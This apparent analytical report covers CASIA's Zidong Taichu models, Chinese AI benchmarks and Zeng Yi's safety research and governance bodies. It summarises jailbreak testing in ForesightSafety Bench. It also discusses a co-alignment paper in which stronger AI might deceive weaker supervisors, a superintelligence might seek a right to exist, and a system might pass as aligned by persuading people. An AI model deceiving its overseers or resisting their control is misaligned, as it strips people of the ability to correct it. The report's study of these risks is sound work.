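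China's best open models are close to the world's best. In December 2025 they barely trailed the leading closed American models on Chatbot Arena, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Shanghai AI Laboratory shows that a state-backed institute can also compete in general ability. Zhao reports that its Intern-S2 model matches Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of advanced mathematics. The laboratory also saved work by building another new model, Atria Dawn Preview, on Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

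Zidong Taichu is hard to place on any of these scales. *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, a University of Hong Kong ranking by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, tested reasoning about images in Chinese, which should have suited Zidong Taichu well. The ranking put OpenAI's GPT-5 first with 91% and ByteDance's Doubao highest among Chinese models with 85%. Qwen, Kimi and GLM models scored between 78% and 81%. Zidong Taichu is not among the 18 highest-ranked models, and it is unclear whether the researchers tested it. Turing Post's guide also leaves it out.

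Evaluators tend to test the models that people ask about, so Zidong Taichu's missing scores are better evidence of weak demand among general users than of weak performance. Obscurity doesn't fully explain them, though, because Artificial Analysis' *G9v3-39A5B vs. GLM-5 (Reasoning)* includes a score for a model from AI9Stars, a developer with a far lower profile than the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

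The remaining evidence comes from the company's own tests. Yicai's *紫东太初开源ZDTaichu5.0‑9B* (2026) reports the company's claim that ZDTaichu5.0-9B came first among models with up to 10 billion parameters on eight of nine benchmarks of spatial understanding. This suggests a strong specialist model, but does not support the headline of a NetEase article (2026) that placed the model in the "global first tier" of multimodal AI, because the comparison excluded all the large models. The most useful figure would be the improvement over Qwen3.5-9B on the same nine tests, which would measure what the developers added.

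Qwen also has far greater reach. Meinhardt and colleagues found that in September 2025 it became the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. No comparable download figure is available for Zidong Taichu. Its newest version may even add to Qwen's influence, because it depends on Alibaba's work.

Zidong Taichu's developers report more than 1,000 partner companies and 60 applications. The company's general manager told Hubei Daily that revenue might reach 100 million yuan in 2025. Baidu's AI business took in 13.6 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, and Moonshot was reportedly raising money at a valuation above $20 billion, according to DoNews (2026). Zidong Taichu is a small business by these standards, although revenue of 100 million yuan would be respectable for a research institute's spin-off.

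### The developers' answer

Wang would probably object that most of these comparisons overlook the team's mission, which he describes as spreading AI through industry on a technology base made in China. He says general models often fit specialist work badly. Hubei's factories can supply sensor readings, equipment logs and images of precision parts, which the team uses to adapt the model to particular jobs.

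In car welding, Zidong Taichu measures the gap between parts and plans a new path for the welding head within milliseconds, whereas workers must reprogram older production lines whenever the product changes. A medical distributor uses the model to identify surgical supplies, and says that a stock count now takes four hours instead of three days. WAIR is setting up five training centres for robots, with about 100 robot companies as partners.

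A model used on a welding line doesn't need a high Chatbot Arena score, so it is reasonable to judge the models by other measures. But the figures come from the developers and their customers, in a provincial newspaper keen to promote local industry. They also don't show how much of the gain comes from Zidong Taichu itself. A distributor might get a similar result by adapting Qwen to its own catalogue, but finding out would require testing both models on the same stock.

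The case for a domestic technology base was stronger in 2021 than it is now. Ding and Xiao found only three models out of 26 whose developers explicitly said they had trained them without Nvidia chips, and CASIA's early struggles with Ascend probably helped Huawei improve its software. But by June 2026, the delivery company Meituan had trained LongCat-2.0, an open model with more than a trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese chips (DoNews, 2026). Commercial developers can now provide much of the independence that the academy paid CASIA to pursue, and at a far larger scale.

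## AI ethics and safety work at the same institute

Zeng Yi's group does CASIA's best-known work on AI safety and shares some history with MAIS. A Tsinghua University profile lists Zeng as deputy director of the centre for brain-inspired intelligence, which CASIA formed mainly out of NLPR in 2015. That year CASIA helped the academy's neuroscientists in Shanghai set up a joint centre for brain science, according to CASIA's 2016 profile of NLPR. The Shanghai centre now hosts the state key laboratory for brain-inspired intelligence.

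Zeng directs CASIA's Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab and its research centre for AI ethics and governance. His BrainCog Lab page also lists him as a principal investigator at the Shanghai centre. His group therefore seems closer to the newer state key laboratory than to MAIS, though it is unclear whether it formally belongs to either. The group's main safety papers from 2025 and 2026 name the CASIA lab but neither state key laboratory.

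### From ethical principles to superintelligence

Zeng also headed the ethics centre at BAAI, which issued the Beijing AI Principles in 2019 with CASIA, Peking University, Tsinghua and others. The voluntary principles cover the development, use and governance of AI, and encourage research on the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost everything. Zeng's group later built the AGILE Index, which compares how countries govern AI.

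Much of his influence is international. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) notes that he served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI and warned the Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction. In China, he sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance policy.

Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the World Internet Conference report *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), whose contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, BAAI and China Telecom. In March 2026 Zeng chaired a meeting of more than 50 experts to plan another report, on frontier AI, according to the World Internet Conference (2026).

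*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) is probably the report from Zeng's programme, since the subject and wording match. It grades countries on their capacity for safety research. Some domestic research or international cooperation is enough for a C, while the top grade, S, requires research that connects institutions, funding, methods and results. Countries also get credit for publishing safety benchmarks that foreign institutions use. Zeng's institute publishes such a benchmark, so if the report is from his programme, the graders have a conflict of interest on that criterion.

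### The argument for "super co-alignment"

Superalignment is the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intentions. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that current methods will not solve it. The most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Those judgements are of little use once people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. Developers could have a weaker AI supervise a stronger one, but the stronger one might learn to deceive its supervisor. A superintelligence might also have no reason to keep learning from something less intelligent.

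Zeng and colleagues would keep external oversight, in which automated tools look for misaligned values inside the system and people make the final decisions. They would also try to give AI moral motives of its own. Developers would first give the system a sense of self, including an awareness of how its actions affect others, and then add theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want) and empathy. Zeng and colleagues take as their model the evolution of mammals, whose care for their offspring gradually widened to mates, kin and larger groups. They argue that the work has to start early, while people can still control the systems.

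The "co" in co-alignment means that people would eventually have to adapt too. Zeng and colleagues expect a superintelligence to outgrow human-centred values and to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. Under the proposed principles, people would respect AI's privacy, AI would behave altruistically and keep people safe, and both would work towards mutual trust.

The criticism of human feedback is sound, and many alignment researchers share it. The proposed remedy has much weaker support. Mammals evolved empathy while living among animals they depended on, but a superintelligence may not depend on anyone. Empathetic people also routinely favour their own group. Zeng and colleagues accept that theory of mind could make an AI better at deception, so they want external oversight as well, but their argument starts from the premise that people can't reliably oversee a superintelligence.

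The paper's solution is to instil good motives before that point. This depends on those motives surviving as the system improves itself, and the paper offers no evidence that they would. It reports no new experiments. It cites two earlier studies of agents that put others first when interests conflict, but these don't show that a far more capable system would do the same.

Sharing the choice of values with AI creates another difficulty. If human values ought to change along with AI, a system could pass as aligned by persuading people to accept its goals. Zeng and colleagues leave the final decision to people but give no procedure for resolving a disagreement. They call the principles "a very initial design" and acknowledge that nothing guarantees harmony.

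They also argue that today's AI cannot really think because it lacks a self, and cite Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". But Descartes inferred that he existed from the fact that he was thinking, which does not show that a machine needs a built-in self before it can think. Little in the safety argument depends on this claim.

### How the group tests models

In the group's *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models on 94 kinds of risk, grouped under 20 headings. Seven headings cover basic safety, such as privacy, illegal use and an AI agent's response to being interrupted. Five cover newer risks, including those involving robots, scientific research and loss of control, and eight cover industries such as healthcare and finance. The researchers ran the tests with ordinary prompts and then with five kinds of jailbreak, which are attempts to trick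 a model into ignoring its safety training.

Anthropic's Claude models did best overall, with DeepSeek's and OpenAI's GPT models level or close behind. Jailbreaks changed the ranking considerably. Meta's Llama models looked safe when questioned directly, but jailbreaks made attacks on them succeed several times as often, and in some cases far more often than that. Claude's failure rate sometimes fell under jailbreaks. Nearly all the models handled basic and industrial risks well but did worse on risks involving autonomous action, robots, science and social manipulation, and on existential risks.

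This is a broad and useful survey, but Tong and colleagues draw some conclusions too quickly. They found that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version tuned for long reasoning, was less safe than the ordinary V3.2, and treat this as support for a general trade-off between reasoning and safety. One pair of models can't establish that, because the developer may have done less safety training on the specialised version. The overall ranking, which covers 18 of the models, only compares them with each other, so a high place doesn't mean that a model is safe enough to control a robot.

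### The organisations around the group

Zeng leads two of the three bodies below, and CASIA has a formal place in two.

| Body | Who takes part | Main tasks | Powers | CASIA's formal role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Superalignment | CASIA, Peking University and Beijing Normal University | Safety research and trials on frontier models | No documented regulatory powers | Leads the laboratory |
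| Beijing-AISI | Teams from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, three universities and a state think tank, plus partner companies | Evaluation, safeguards and governance research | No documented power to demand access to a model or stop its release | None documented |
| CnAISDA | Eight institutions | Representing China abroad and advising the government | No testing role as of mid-2025 | One of the eight members |

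The superalignment laboratory has more than 50 researchers, according to Beijing Normal University's *Laboratory Profile*. They include psychologists, brain scientists and computer scientists, a mix that suits Zeng's interest in empathy. Zeng directs the laboratory, according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*, and the psychologist Liu Chao is his deputy, according to Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. The city of Beijing unveiled the laboratory in March 2025 as part of a network with six other municipal laboratories. The laboratory's stated aims closely follow the co-alignment paper, particularly its plan to combine external supervision with internal motives.

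Beijing-AISI, which opened in September 2024, answers to the city's bureau of economy and information technology, according to Beijing Normal University. Its job is to connect safety research with companies' self-regulation and with government oversight. The institute says on its Hugging Face page that it is working with partners to build "Safe AI Foundational Models". It is linked to CASIA mainly by people who belong to both. Zeng is Beijing-AISI's founding dean, and many of the benchmark's authors list both organisations. These ties give CASIA's researchers a route to city officials, but Beijing-AISI is not a department of CASIA.

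Zeng had some part in the origins of CnAISDA, the national body. In June 2024 he announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network", and that September he showed a slide at the United Nations bearing a name very close to the one CnAISDA later took. Singer and colleagues report that several groups were then bidding to become China's safety institute, but the organisers chose a coalition, which launched in February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists its members as CASIA, BAAI, Tsinghua, Peking University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and two government-linked research centres. Beijing-AISI is not on the list, so Zeng's formal connection is through CASIA.

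CASIA's seat in CnAISDA brings prestige and contacts but little authority. Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget. Britain's AI safety institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year and has more than 100 staff. Tsinghua is the centre of the coalition, and CnAISDA uses its address and phone number. Singer and colleagues name Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology as members with substantial experience of safety testing, but they do not name CASIA.

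### Alignment work by CASIA's multimodal researchers

Some of CASIA's vision and language researchers also work on alignment, though in a narrower sense. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses human feedback to train multimodal models to give answers that people prefer and to refuse harmful requests. Zeng and colleagues call human feedback "very misleading" as a route to moral AI.

The researchers chose about 30,000 questions on images, video and safety from 10 million examples. Several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated answers. More than 50 people then spent two months scoring the answers for helpfulness, accuracy and ethics, ranking them and explaining their choices. A difficult question about an image could take over eight minutes. The rankings produced more than 120,000 pairs of answers, with one ranked better than the other in each pair.

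The pairs first served to train a reward model, which scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. A standard reward model learns by minimising

−log σ(r(better answer) − r(worse answer))

where r is the score and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the better answer pulls ahead. Zhang and colleagues added a step in which the reward model writes a critique and then bases its score on it. GPT-4o expanded the annotators' short explanations into fuller critiques for training.

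Critiques improved the reward model's accuracy. In a test with 170 pairs, a reward model without them ranked every answer to a question correctly about half the time. Training on the annotators' own notes added 5 percentage points, and the expanded notes brought the total gain to 17. Accuracy reached about 90% when the researchers supplied human critiques during the test, so the model was evidently better at using a good critique to score answers than at writing one.

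Zhang and colleagues then trained three small open models on the pairs, giving more weight to pairs with a large gap between the two scores. The table shows the results in per cent. The attack rate averages six tests of how often harmful or misleading inputs succeeded, so lower is better. The safety score mainly measures refusal of harmful requests, and the win rate comes from a test that compares the quality of different models' answers.

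| Model | Attack rate, before and after | Safety score, before and after | Win rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2, 1 billion parameters | 46.6 → 38.9 | 31.9 → 41.3 | 41.8 → 49.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5 billion | 65.4 → 47.1 | 36.7 → 47.8 | 12.6 → 14.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7 billion | 40.2 → 13.9 | 75.8 → 85.4 | 15.2 → 37.2 |

These are real gains, but the paper overstates them. Zhang and colleagues write that training cut unsafe behaviour by at least 50% and raised the win rate by at least as much. Both claims hold only for the largest model. The attack rate fell by 28% for the smaller LLaVA model and by 17% for InternVL2, or about 31% when InternVL2's average is recalculated from the six tests. Even the largest model got worse at identifying risks, dropping from 82% to 76%. GPT-4o supplied some of the training answers and also graded the benchmarks that needed an AI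 judge, so part of the improvement in conversation may reflect GPT-4o's preferences.

In a follow-up paper, *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to reason about two answers before choosing one. Its reasoning sometimes supported one answer when it chose the other, so they used a second model to check that the two matched. They report improvements of 8.4% and 14.3% over the previous best on two benchmarks. The inconsistency suggests that, in critiques generally, a plausible explanation may not be the reason for the score.

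MM-RLHF has at least two authors with documented links to NLPR. Zhang Yifan describes himself on his personal page as a doctoral student at the "State Key Laboratory of Pattern Recognition", another English name for NLPR. His supervisor, Tan Tieniu, chaired NLPR's academic committee in 2016 and is listed as an author on the preprint but not on the conference version. Ten of the preprint's authors, including Zhang and Tan, list CASIA as an affiliation without naming a laboratory. It is therefore reasonable to count MM-RLHF partly as work from MAIS's tradition, but not as a MAIS project.

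Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, has at least as good a claim to the MM-RLHF paper as CASIA. Zhang did the work as an intern there, and the company's Kwai Keye team, which develops multimodal models, lists MM-RLHF first among its own research. CASIA also publicised the paper in the research news on its website in February 2025.

### Whether any of this governs Zidong Taichu

CASIA employs both Zeng and Wang Jinqiao, who leads the work on Zidong Taichu, and could presumably ask Zeng's group to test Wang's models. It is unclear whether CASIA has done so. Wang is not an author of the co-alignment paper, the safety benchmark, MM-RLHF or R1-Reward. There may be other joint papers or shared staff, but neither would amount to oversight. Oversight would require the safety researchers to have access to a model before its release and some right to delay that release, and no such arrangement is documented.

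Outside the institute, the superalignment laboratory plans trials on frontier models, but its stated aims don't mention Zidong Taichu. CnAISDA was not set up to test models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* concludes that Beijing still has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

Binding rules are more likely to come from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan names it the best counterpart for American officials on mandatory testing. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already require providers to assess their services, but Singer and colleagues say those assessments mainly check for politically sensitive content. A public service built on Zidong Taichu could pass the assessments without anyone testing how the model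 behaves in a robot.

That matters more since the release of ZDTaichu5.0-9B, which is meant largely for robots, because Tong and colleagues found robotics to be one of the weaker areas across the models they tested. The seven model families they highlight include Alibaba's Qwen but not Zidong Taichu. ZDTaichu5.0-9B is built on a Qwen model, but Qwen's results can't be assumed to apply to it because further training can change how safely a model behaves. The weights of ZDTaichu5.0-9B and the benchmark are public, so Zeng's group could run the robot safety tests without waiting for the developers to ask.
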